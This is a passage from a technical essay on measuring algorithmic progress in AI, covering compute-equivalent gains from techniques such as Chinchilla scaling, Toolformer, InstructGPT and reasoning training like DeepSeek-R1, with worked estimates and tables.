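The Chinchilla correction and mixture of experts are easy to classify as innovations that make a capability cheaper. Until 2022, developers built networks that were too large for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments showed that smaller networks and more text gave better results for the same compute. Aschenbrenner puts the gain in compute efficiency at threefold or more. He also estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grew about threefold a year. At that rate, the old recipe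 would have reached the same level roughly a year later. Byrnes suspects that nobody found the mistake earlier because it wasted little compute until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many large runs. He puts the gain from mixture of experts at two- or threefold.

Whether an innovation reduces the compute a capability needs or makes the capability possible can change with time, as the transformer shows. In 2017 it translated text better than recurrent networks and took less compute to train, but translation was an existing task. Its advantage grew with scale. In Gundlach's experiments, the LSTM was about 3,360 times less compute-efficient at a 2023 compute budget, counting the other innovations as well. GPT-4 took at least $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the same factor held at that scale, the old recipe would have needed about $2.7 \times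 10^{28}$ FLOP, more than anyone had available.

Transformers became useful for new kinds of tasks only after developers had scaled them up. Eth and Davidson point out that GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, yet it could write working code and hold a coherent dialogue, which GPT-2 couldn't. The new abilities came from the added compute. Pilz and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. They distinguish performance, a direct measure such as prediction loss, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve. Capabilities may emerge abruptly even though performance improves continuously, so a modest efficiency gain can make a model useful for a new task.

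Distillation can't give the field as a whole a new capability, since the teacher model already has it. But it may be the only way for a developer who could never have afforded to train the teacher to get a comparable model. A user may also gain something new if the student runs on a laptop and the teacher doesn't. Byrnes classifies distillation under data and thinks it explains most of the fall in inference costs. A commenter argued that distillation should give only a single jump. Byrnes answered that the teachers keep improving, so one developer might distill Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another might later distill Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion that scores as well as the first. The commenter agreed that this would keep costs falling.

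The tests conflict most over training on human feedback. A base model learns to continue internet text, and more compute makes it better at that. On the internet, a question is often followed by another question, so even an excellent predictor may not answer the question it is given. With a carefully written prompt it probably would, so the result of the unlimited-compute test depends on whether prompting counts as part of the old method.

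The budget test puts training on human feedback in both categories. In OpenAI's original experiment, according to Aschenbrenner, people rated a small model trained this way as highly as an untuned model more than a hundred times larger. The larger model already existed, so human feedback had made its level of performance cheaper to reach. But OpenAI also trained its full-size model on human feedback, and there was no larger untuned model for comparison. The user test is clearer, because ChatGPT gave the public an assistant that would respond to ordinary requests. Even so, Eth and Davidson ask how to measure the progress ChatGPT represents, since it was GPT-3.5 modified for dialogue and given a good interface.

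Image input is the closest to a clear case of an innovation making a capability possible. A text-only model cannot receive a photograph, however much compute went into training it. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay on how much better AI systems become as effective compute grows, compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams. Because GPT-3.5 couldn't process images, the comparison used GPT-4 without vision, although that limits its score on some tests. But even here, whether the capability counts as new depends on which older method it is compared with. Programs that labeled photographs existed long before GPT-4, and passing their output to a text model would have handled some of the same tasks, though badly.

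### Is a paradigm shift an infinite gain?

If an old method can't reach a result with any amount of training compute, the new method's compute-equivalent gain (how many times more compute the old method would need to match it) seems to be infinite. This came up in an online exchange about Tom Davidson's forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. He thought that fitting 30 years of AI progress into one year would require either an efficiency gain of about 30 orders of magnitude or "a major paradigm shift that enables massive progress without significant increases in effective compute".

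A reader was confused by the second option, since any rise in capability should count as a rise in effective compute. The reader suggested that Davidson might have meant that no amount of compute in the old paradigm would be enough, which would make the increase infinite. Davidson replied that the result depends on which paradigm supplies the unit. He imagined a new paradigm in which doubling the compute helps as much as multiplying it by 1,000 does today. Ten years of progress at recent rates is about ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. The same progress in the new paradigm would take a little over three doublings, or about ten times the compute. The gain is therefore enormous but finite in the old paradigm's units and small in the new one's.

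Whether an old method can match a new one with enough compute depends on the shape of the old method's curve. On the straight line that Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted, it always can. Matching a gain of $\Delta C$ takes $e^{\Delta C / k}$ times the compute, where $k$ is the line's slope, or about 520 times for a jump as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. However, the scaling law for prediction loss has a floor, $E$, and if a new method gets below the old method's floor, no amount of compute will let the old method catch up.

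Limited data can also create a floor. Aschenbrenner cites research in which repeating the same training text stopped helping much after about 16 passes. If no more text is available, a method that learns more from each page may reach levels that the old one can't reach with any amount of compute. Someone who assumes unlimited data would say the same method only saves compute. People who apply the unlimited-compute test therefore need to state what else they assume is unlimited, but they seldom do.

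Davidson avoids the problem by choosing a different unit. He counts a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it speeds up AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the model would. He acknowledges that this conversion requires speculative assumptions. It is also hard to apply when extra copies can't substitute for the new capability. For example, a text-only model can't read an X-ray, however many copies are run.

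### Why the line moves

Most innovations, when they arrive, make old capabilities cheaper and new ones possible. According to Amodei, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use. Redwood Research suggests that once AI systems match top human experts, a developer might plausibly use a tenfold gain in effective compute to run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and better by a little over one standard deviation of human ability in the field. The extra copies and speed would provide more of an existing capability, while the better performance might include things no earlier system could do. Redwood calls these figures speculative, but developers already choose between quantity and quality.

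As budgets grow, an innovation that once made a capability possible can come to look like one that only saves compute. Suppose that in 2019 someone had found a method a thousand times as efficient as the one behind GPT-2, which took about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to train. With GPT-2's budget, the new method would have reached a level that the old one needed $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach, far more than any training run of the time used. By the budget test, the new method would have made that level possible. GPT-4 took at least twice that much compute, so by 2023 the old method could have reached the same level, and the new one would have seemed only to save compute. But with the 2023 budget, the new method would have reached levels that were still out of reach for the old one.

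Whether an innovation makes a capability cheaper or makes it possible also depends on whose budget counts. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a "Capability X" that no developer can reach at first. As efficiency steadily improves, the largest investor reaches it first and smaller ones follow, so the same improvement makes Capability X possible for each of them at a different date.

People at the time can also misjudge whether a capability needs new algorithms or only a bigger budget. When researchers published the MATH benchmark in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of its problems. The paper warned that "simply increasing budgets and model parameter counts will be impractical" if trends continued, and that progress would probably need new algorithms. By mid-2022 Google's Minerva had solved 50%, which Aschenbrenner treats as a warning against betting on such limits. But Minerva was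 not only large. It also used extra training on mathematical text, step-by-step prompting and a vote among many attempted answers, so its success doesn't show that a bigger budget alone would have been enough.

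## Converting an innovation into extra training compute

Minerva scored 50% on the MATH benchmark by combining several techniques, and the score alone doesn't show how large a model would have needed to be to match it without them. To estimate this, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked at techniques that developers add to a model after pre-training, including Minerva's. They estimated how much extra pre-training compute would have raised the score by the same amount, and called this the compute-equivalent gain.

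Comparing innovations requires a common unit. A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is not equivalent to a ten-point gain on a general knowledge test, and neither is easy to compare with a fall in perplexity. Training compute is a reasonable choice because a larger training run improves nearly everything a language model does.

### The definition

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute $C$, without the new technique, and measure its performance $p$.
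2. Train a model with the same compute $C$, add the technique, and measure its performance $p^*$.
3. Estimate $C'$, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide to get the compute-equivalent gain, $C'/C$.

The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, dividing the compute budget between network size and training text to get the best performance. Otherwise $C$ is not the least compute that reaches $p$, and part of the ratio reflects wasted compute.

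The first two steps are measurements. The third, like estimates of effective compute, usually depends on a training run that nobody has done. On the graph of capability against compute, the gain is the horizontal distance between the new method's result and the old method's curve.

### Toolformer

Toolformer, a language model from 2023, shows how the calculation works in practice. Its developers started with GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. GPT-J took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, so it took about

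$$6 \times (6 \times 10^{9}) \times (2{,}000 \times 128 \times 1{,}024) \approx 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or less than 0.1% of the original training compute.

The comparison model is GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and no tools, and took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Toolformer beat it on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. A model without tools would therefore need more compute than GPT-3 to match Toolformer on these tests, which gives

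$$\frac{C'}{C} > \frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{1.5 \times 10^{22}} \approx 20.$$

On question answering, Toolformer beat OPT-66B, which used about 7 times as much training compute, so the gain on that task is more than 7. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it had a translation tool, so the gain there is about 1.

Even "over 20" is uncertain. GPT-J and GPT-3 have different designs and training data, so tools may not explain the whole difference between Toolformer and GPT-3. GPT-3 also wasn't compute-optimal, since it was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla recipe. A model with a better ratio of tokens to parameters could have reached GPT-3's scores with less compute, which would lower the bound.

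### Why most of the estimates are inequalities

Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running experiments. They looked for a smaller model with a technique that beat a larger model without it, and divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's. This ratio is a lower bound because, without the technique, matching the smaller model's score would take more compute than the larger model used, if it were possible at all. The published results seldom show how much more. When several pairs of models qualified, the researchers generally kept the one with the highest ratio.

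The lower bound on an innovation's gain depends partly on which models a company has trained. All GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their number of parameters. Few-shot prompting (putting a few solved examples in the prompt) has a gain of over 26 on a set of language tasks, because a GPT-3 model using it beat the largest GPT-3 model, which was 26 times bigger and did not use it. If OpenAI had also trained a model ten times larger than the largest GPT-3, and it too had scored lower than the small model, the gain would be over 260.

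To make WebGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser. Using eight times as many demonstrations helped more than enlarging the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, so the gain is over 13. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give true answers, OpenAI also had the model write several answers and submit the best. A version with only 760 million parameters improved more from these additions than from growing to 175 billion, so the gain is over 220.

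These are some of the published estimates, with what each technique costs:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and time | About 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | Over 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
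| Verifier that checks 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on coding | None | About 80 |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | 1 |

These results describe models from 2020 to 2023, mostly GPT-3, Google's PaLM and their relatives. Developers now routinely build human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and tool use into commercial models, so adding them to a 2026 model would not produce similar gains. The method is still in use, and later researchers have also applied it to architectures and optimizers.

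### When no amount of compute is enough

The third step assumes that the old method would eventually reach the new score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old method's score on some test follows

$$P(C) = 70\left(1 - \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.3}\right),$$

where $C_0$ is the compute at which the score rises above zero. More compute always helps, but the score never quite reaches 70. Rearranging gives the compute needed for any target score $P^*$ below 70:

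$$\frac{C'}{C_0} = \left(\frac{70}{70 - P^*}\right)^{1/0.3}.$$

Suppose that the largest run so far used 1,000 times $C_0$ and scored 61.2, and that someone then adds a new technique at the same compute. The gain depends on the new score as follows:

| Score with the technique | Compute the old method needs | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 6,600 × $C_0$ | 6.6 |
| 68 | 140,000 × $C_0$ | 140 |
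| 69 | 1.4 million × $C_0$ | 1,400 |
| 69.9 | 3 billion × $C_0$ | 3 million |
| 71 | No amount is enough | Undefined |

Raising a technique's score from 69 to 69.9 multiplies its compute-equivalent gain by more than 2,000, although no user would notice the difference. At 71 the technique has no finite gain. Calling the gain infinite doesn't help much, because techniques that scored 71 and 100 would then have the same value.

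In practice, researchers don't know where the old curve levels off. They often fit a straight line to a few scores from existing models, with compute on a logarithmic scale. In this example, the old method scores 52.4 at 100 times $C_0$ and 61.2 at 1,000 times. A straight line through those two points reaches 71 at about 13 times the larger budget, so a researcher would report a gain of about 13, even though the old method can never reach 71.

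A straight line has the opposite effect when the old method barely improves with scale. Davidson and colleagues used this approach for a verifier trained on human grades for each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. Multiplying pre-training compute by 200 raised scores by 20 points, and step-by-step grading raised them by 8, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by $200^{8/20}$, or about 8. If the same increase in compute had raised scores by only 10 points, the gain would have been $200^{8/10}$, or about 69. A technique can therefore have a high figure because it works well or because scaling works badly.

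Minerva, a fine-tuned version of PaLM, probably benefited from both. A straight-line fit gives its extra training and its vote among many answers a combined gain of 12 on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions and 1.2 million on MATH. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausibly high and instead reported "over 2,000" for the hardest mathematics tests.

Some techniques can't be converted into extra training compute. Voyager, a scaffold around GPT-4, plays the video game Minecraft and saves the skills it learns as code. Another system connects GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and synthesizes chemicals. A language model alone scores zero on such tasks at any size, because it can't act on the game or the equipment. Likewise, more training on old text can't tell a model about events after its training cutoff. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure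 for most scaffolds. They suggested comparing one agent design with another, so that the baseline can at least attempt the task.

### One technique, many gains

InstructGPT has the largest gain in the table, and the figure depends almost entirely on the task. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 human demonstrations of following instructions. It then trained a reward model to predict which of several answers people would prefer, and used that model's scores for reinforcement learning.

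People comparing the answers preferred the fine-tuned model by a larger margin than a 30-fold increase in compute had produced. Reinforcement learning added a further gain, larger than the one from a 130-fold increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two factors to get 3,900. No pair of models differs in compute by that much, so the figure also depends on the assumption that the gains multiply.

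On three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA and two summarization tests, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which gives a gain of over 130 times. On many standard language benchmarks there was little or no gain. Davidson and colleagues called the preference figure too optimistic because the training had directly optimized for human preferences.

The gain also varies by task for techniques that seem more general. Chain-of-thought prompting, which includes examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, has a gain of about 9 on two sets of mathematical word problems and over 67 on a puzzle that involves joining letters from several words. A method that looks up similar passages in a large store of text has a gain of 43 on one set of Wikipedia articles and almost none on two other tests.

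Twenty times more training compute would also improve a model's translation, general knowledge and probably its coding, whereas Toolformer's calculator improves only the model's arithmetic. A compute-equivalent gain of 20 on one test is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer would prefer the technique or the compute.

Averaging over tasks wouldn't solve the problem, because the inventors of a technique choose which tests to report and have a reason to pick ones where it does well and a larger model does badly. When Davidson and colleagues checked chain-of-thought prompting against newer models and a different set of tests, they found much smaller gains. This may be partly because the largest PaLM model, like GPT-3, was trained on too little text for its size, which made scaling look less effective than it was.

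### Gains that grow with scale

The original method measures each technique's gain at one model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues replace that single number with a function. For an old method $A$ and a new method $A'$, they define $f(C)$ so that $A'$ with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as $A$ with compute $C$. A published gain is the value of $f$ at one level of compute.

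They modeled loss as a power law above a fixed floor. Suppose the remaining loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one. Setting the two equal and solving gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1 - \alpha/\beta}.$$

If the exponents are equal ($\beta = \alpha$), the gain is the same at every compute budget. If the new method's loss falls faster with compute ($\beta > \alpha$), the gain grows with the budget.

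The comparison between the transformer and the LSTM fits the second case. At a loss of 5.3, which the smallest models can reach, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. At a loss of 4.4 it was 29 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the two curves to larger budgets. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, got their figures from the training compute of translation models in the original transformer paper. Together, these estimates show how much the gain depends on scale:

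| Where the comparison is made | Transformer's gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 | Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 | Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues |
| Translation models of 2017 | 20 to 50 | Published results, from Sanderson and colleagues |
| Typical budget of 2017 | About 77 | Extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues |
| Budget of 2023 ($1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP) | 352 | Extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, using older rules for sizing transformers |

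The last figure is one factor in the 3,360-fold total for all innovations up to 2023. The Chinchilla correction contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6.

The extrapolated figures are much less reliable than the measured ones because the 2023 budget is almost five orders of magnitude larger than the largest transformer run in the experiments. An earlier version of the paper, in which the largest LSTM had 11.2 million parameters instead of 20.5 million, gave a total of 6,930 for the same budget. The revision halved that total, although the measured gains at small scale rose slightly.

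A gain that varies with scale also makes the definition ambiguous, as Davidson and colleagues recognized. The gain could be how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one, or how much less the new one needs to match the old. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $f(C) = 10 \times (C/10^{16})^{0.25}$, and that a developer has $10^{20}$ FLOP. The new method can match the old method's result at that budget with a hundredth of the compute. But if the developer spends the full budget on the new method, the old one would need about $4.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to match it, or 460 times as much. The gain at this budget can therefore be correctly given as either 100 or 460.

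The choice of baseline matters even more for rates of progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a growing budget. In an earlier version of their analysis, the efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Extrapolating the 63% rate would predict rapid algorithmic progress even though the developer's algorithms never change.

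An innovation's gains don't always grow smoothly with scale. The Chinchilla correction's advantage first shrinks and then grows, because the older recipe was close to right at the sizes its inventors had tested. Sanderson and colleagues tested several techniques on small versions of GPT-2 and found that those they expected to need large compute budgets made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline as the model grew. Their experiments stopped at 165 million parameters, so they don't show how much these techniques help larger models. Josephson, one of the same researchers, points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that a developer without much compute might discard such a technique before discovering its value.

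In an appendix, Gundlach and colleagues note that $f$ may be undefined at performance levels the old method can't reach. If $f$ is constant, researchers can measure it at any level, so small experiments are enough, but nobody can confirm from small experiments alone that $f$ is constant.

### What the ratio leaves out

The compute-equivalent gain compares training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model. This omission can matter a lot, as with the verifier in the table. OpenAI fine-tuned a model to judge whether solutions to mathematical word problems were correct. At test time, the original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, the verifier rated them, and the system submitted the highest-rated one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one, so the gain is over 26.

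Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as writing one. If inference compute is proportional to the number of parameters, the large model uses about 26 times as much compute as the small one to write a solution. The small model with its verifier therefore uses about eight times as much compute per question as the large model it beat.

Training the small model instead of the large one saves about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. At two operations per parameter per token and 200 tokens per solution, a verified answer from the small model takes about $5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, compared with $7 \times 10^{13}$ for one answer from the large model. The extra inference cancels the saving after roughly 700 million questions, so how much it matters depends on how heavily people use the system, as in Scher and Shah's disagreement about catch-up progress.

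Other techniques more clearly trade extra compute at run time for less training compute. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions, generates many candidate programs and submits a few. Its 300-million-parameter version with a million candidates beat the 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand. That is a more than 100-fold gain in training compute, but only because the smaller model generated 1,000 times as many programs. The roughly tenfold gain that Gundlach and colleagues cite for reasoning models also leaves out the extra compute used at run time.

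Researchers also disagree about what to put in the ratio. Sanderson and colleagues define it in operations, but their estimate of 11 for DeepSeek-V3 over Llama 3.1 405B comes from the hours each developer's chips ran, and the two developers used different chips. They also credit FlashAttention, a faster way of computing the transformer's attention, with part of a 3.5-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Under the definition in operations, its compute-equivalent gain should therefore be 1.

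Some valuable innovations convert into little extra compute for similar reasons. According to Gundlach and colleagues, several components they tested barely improved efficiency but made training more stable, so large runs were less likely to fail. Methods for dividing a model among thousands of chips don't reduce the operations needed for a given result, but nobody could train the largest models without them.

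### Why gains don't multiply

If one technique has a gain of 2 and another a gain of 3, using both should give a gain of 6, provided each technique moves the old curve by the same distance whether or not the other is present. The evidence suggests that this condition often isn't met.

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the efficiency gains from separate innovations multiply. They replaced the components of a modern transformer one at a time with older ones and measured how much each replacement reduced efficiency. Multiplying the separate results for four components predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with all four replaced, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. When they included the change from the LSTM to the transformer, the predicted ratio was 21.7 and the measured ratio was 7.9.

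They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who swapped modern parts for old ones one at a time would overestimate how much each modern part had contributed. AI components can also suit one architecture but not another. For example, the optimizer Adam makes transformers more efficient, but the best LSTMs mostly used other optimizers.

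Post-training techniques can overlap. A calculator and a verifier can both catch the same arithmetic mistake, so multiplying their gains would count some corrections twice. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish in this way, but they had too few studies that tested techniques both separately and together to test this.

AlphaCode offers a partial test because DeepMind added its improvements one at a time. The 1-billion-parameter model solved 6.7% of problems before the additions and 12.2% after all six, but three of the six lowered the score slightly when added. Giving the model information about each problem's topic and difficulty, for example, lowered the score from 7.7% to 6.8%. A change of that size might be noise, or the addition's value might depend on which others are already there. Either way, nobody could assign each of the six a gain and multiply the gains to get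 the total.

### When the ratio is still informative

The compute-equivalent gain works best for modest changes to a model's design, when researchers can train both versions over the same range of scores. One example is rotary position encoding, which gives a transformer each token's position in the text. Gundlach and colleagues found it 1.44 times as efficient as the original encoding, and they cite other estimates of 1.1 to 1.7. Their modern and older transformers also improved with scale at nearly the same rate, so these gains probably hold somewhat beyond the sizes they tested.

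For techniques that developers add after pre-training, the training-compute equivalent is most useful as a rough guide to how much a finished model could still improve. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, but they think that together the estimates show cheap additions can match a 10- or 100-fold increase in pre-training compute on particular tasks. The selection of favorable tests probably biases the estimates upward. Still, this matters for rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute, because fine-tuning that costs less than 1% of the original run can give a model below the threshold some of the abilities of one above it.

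An individual estimate is more trustworthy when a model without the technique has already scored higher than the model with it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM did slightly better than the 62-billion-parameter Minerva, a fine-tuned version of PaLM. About nine times the compute was therefore enough to make up for the lack of fine-tuning, and the estimate that fine-tuning was worth 5 times the training compute falls between two models that exist. On MATH, even the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the largest PaLM. The estimate of 1,700 times for the same fine-tuning is less trustworthy because it lies far beyond any PaLM that Google trained.

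## Reasoning training

In reasoning training, a model learns from its own attempts at problems, whereas Google improved PaLM's mathematics by fine-tuning it on mathematical text that people had written. Developers give the model questions whose answers software can check, and use reinforcement learning to make successful attempts more likely. The model learns to write much longer solutions, so it uses more inference compute on each question.

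OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training in detail.

### How it works

Guo and colleagues started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by repeating four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, each with its reasoning first and its final answer at the end.
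2. A program checks each final answer, by comparing it with the known solution or by running code against test cases, and gives a reward if it is right. The program doesn't judge the reasoning.
3. The training software compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with limits on how far one update can go.

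If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer earns a reward of 1, the right answers get a score of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them about how to answer the question correctly.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training rounds of 32 questions each. It had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. As it learned to check and revise its work, its answers grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. When the researchers doubled the maximum answer length late in training, both answer length and scores jumped.

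R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers added training on examples of readable reasoning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful answers. The whole process, including R1-Zero but not the base model, cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

The published settings also give an upper bound on the number of operations. If all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's training answers had run to the maximum length, the model would have written about $2.1 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. At two operations per active parameter to write a token and six to train on it, with 37 billion active parameters, the total is about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, less than 2% of the $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP used to pre-train the base model.

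### A tenfold gain on some tests

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to estimate how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute to get a compute-equivalent gain. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o, and reasoning training probably added less than 20% to GPT-4o's compute.

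On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its highest effort setting had a gain of about 9. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for o1-preview and o3, on the hardest problems in MATH and a practice version of the AIME. They also compared two Anthropic models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central figure of about 10.

Ho and Berg thought reasoning training was plausibly a bigger improvement than the transformer, at least on these tests. That looks doubtful, because Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 on translation in 2017, and the gain probably grew with scale.

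The gain varied widely between tasks. According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI found minimal improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing. Reasoning models also did little better than other models on a creative writing benchmark and on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can identify where a photograph was taken. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch tracks, but rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others.

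Ho and Berg suspect that the main reason is how easily software can check the answers, since a short story has no single correct answer to check against. The pattern has exceptions. For example, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, although GPT-4.5 probably took more compute to train and has a reputation for good writing.

Broader trends also suggest that the gains are concentrated in tasks with checkable answers. The top score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. o1 came out five months after that date, so reasoning training can't explain all of the change. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three measures, all weighted toward programming and mathematics. It did not speed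 up on a fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Ho and Berg list several reasons to distrust their figure. They had enough data for only two families of models, and some of the test questions may have leaked into training data. They also couldn't account for other improvements in methods, which OpenAI's later GPT models had along with more compute. The fitted curve therefore overstates the effect of compute and probably understates the gain from reasoning. The hypothetical pre-training run needed to match a very large gain may be impossible, because there isn't enough text. The biggest omission is the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer questions.

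### Paying for longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", which let Ho and Berg separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. Each accounted for roughly half of the gain, which for a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3 from each, because gains multiply. The gain from training also came with longer answers, since even without extended thinking Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Turning on extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by another 10 to 20.

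As with OpenAI's verifier, how much this matters depends on how many questions people ask. Suppose a reasoning model built like R1 takes about $3.35 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train in total, and an ordinary model, without reasoning training, could match it with ten times the pre-training compute, or $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If its developers divided the increase evenly between parameters and text, the ordinary model would have about 117 billion active parameters.

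On one set of competition problems, GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens per answer and R1 about ten times as many. With answers of those lengths, the ordinary model would use $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per question and the reasoning model $5.3 \times 10^{14}$. These are the totals for training and inference together:

| Questions answered | Reasoning model (FLOP) | Ordinary model (FLOP) | Ordinary model's total as a multiple |
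|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9.8 |
| 1 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9.8 |
| 1 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 |
| 10 billion | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 |
| 82 billion | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.38 |

Answering even a million questions takes little compute compared with pre-training. A model's inference compute matches its pre-training compute only after it has generated about three times as many tokens as it trained on, which for R1 is about 44 trillion. A research group or an attacker with a modest number of tasks can therefore ignore the extra inference compute.

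A popular chatbot could use up the reasoning model's advantage quickly. Epoch AI thinks ChatGPT probably has close to a billion weekly users. If each asked ten competition mathematics questions a week, the advantage would be gone in about eight weeks. That assumes the reasoning model's answers are 10 times as long as the ordinary model's. If they were 20 times as long, the two would break even at 33 billion questions, or in a little over three weeks. In practice, most questions are easier than competition mathematics, and R1 writes less for easy ones, so the advantage would probably last longer.

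A fair comparison should also let the ordinary model use more inference compute, for example by answering many times and submitting the most common answer. Guo and colleagues found that this helped GPT-4o very little. Voting over 64 answers raised its AIME score from 9.3% to 13.4%, against 79.8% for a single answer from R1. On the other competition problems, voting over 16 answers used more tokens in total than R1 did and still brought little improvement. GPT-4o starts each attempt from scratch, whereas R1 can go back and correct a mistake within an answer.

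Repeated attempts are more useful when something can pick out the right one. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, measured the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. They fitted scaling laws to 106 small models and looked for the best way to divide a training budget between model size and training text when the inference budget is also fixed. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute, so the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla recipe suggests. The models all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the results are weak evidence about the AIME. But they do show that an ordinary model designed to minimize training compute isn't the best baseline when inference compute is also counted.

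### Why small models gain less

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model solves a problem once in 20 tries, 16 answers have a 56% chance of including at least one correct one. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 tries, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all the compute spent on that question is wasted.

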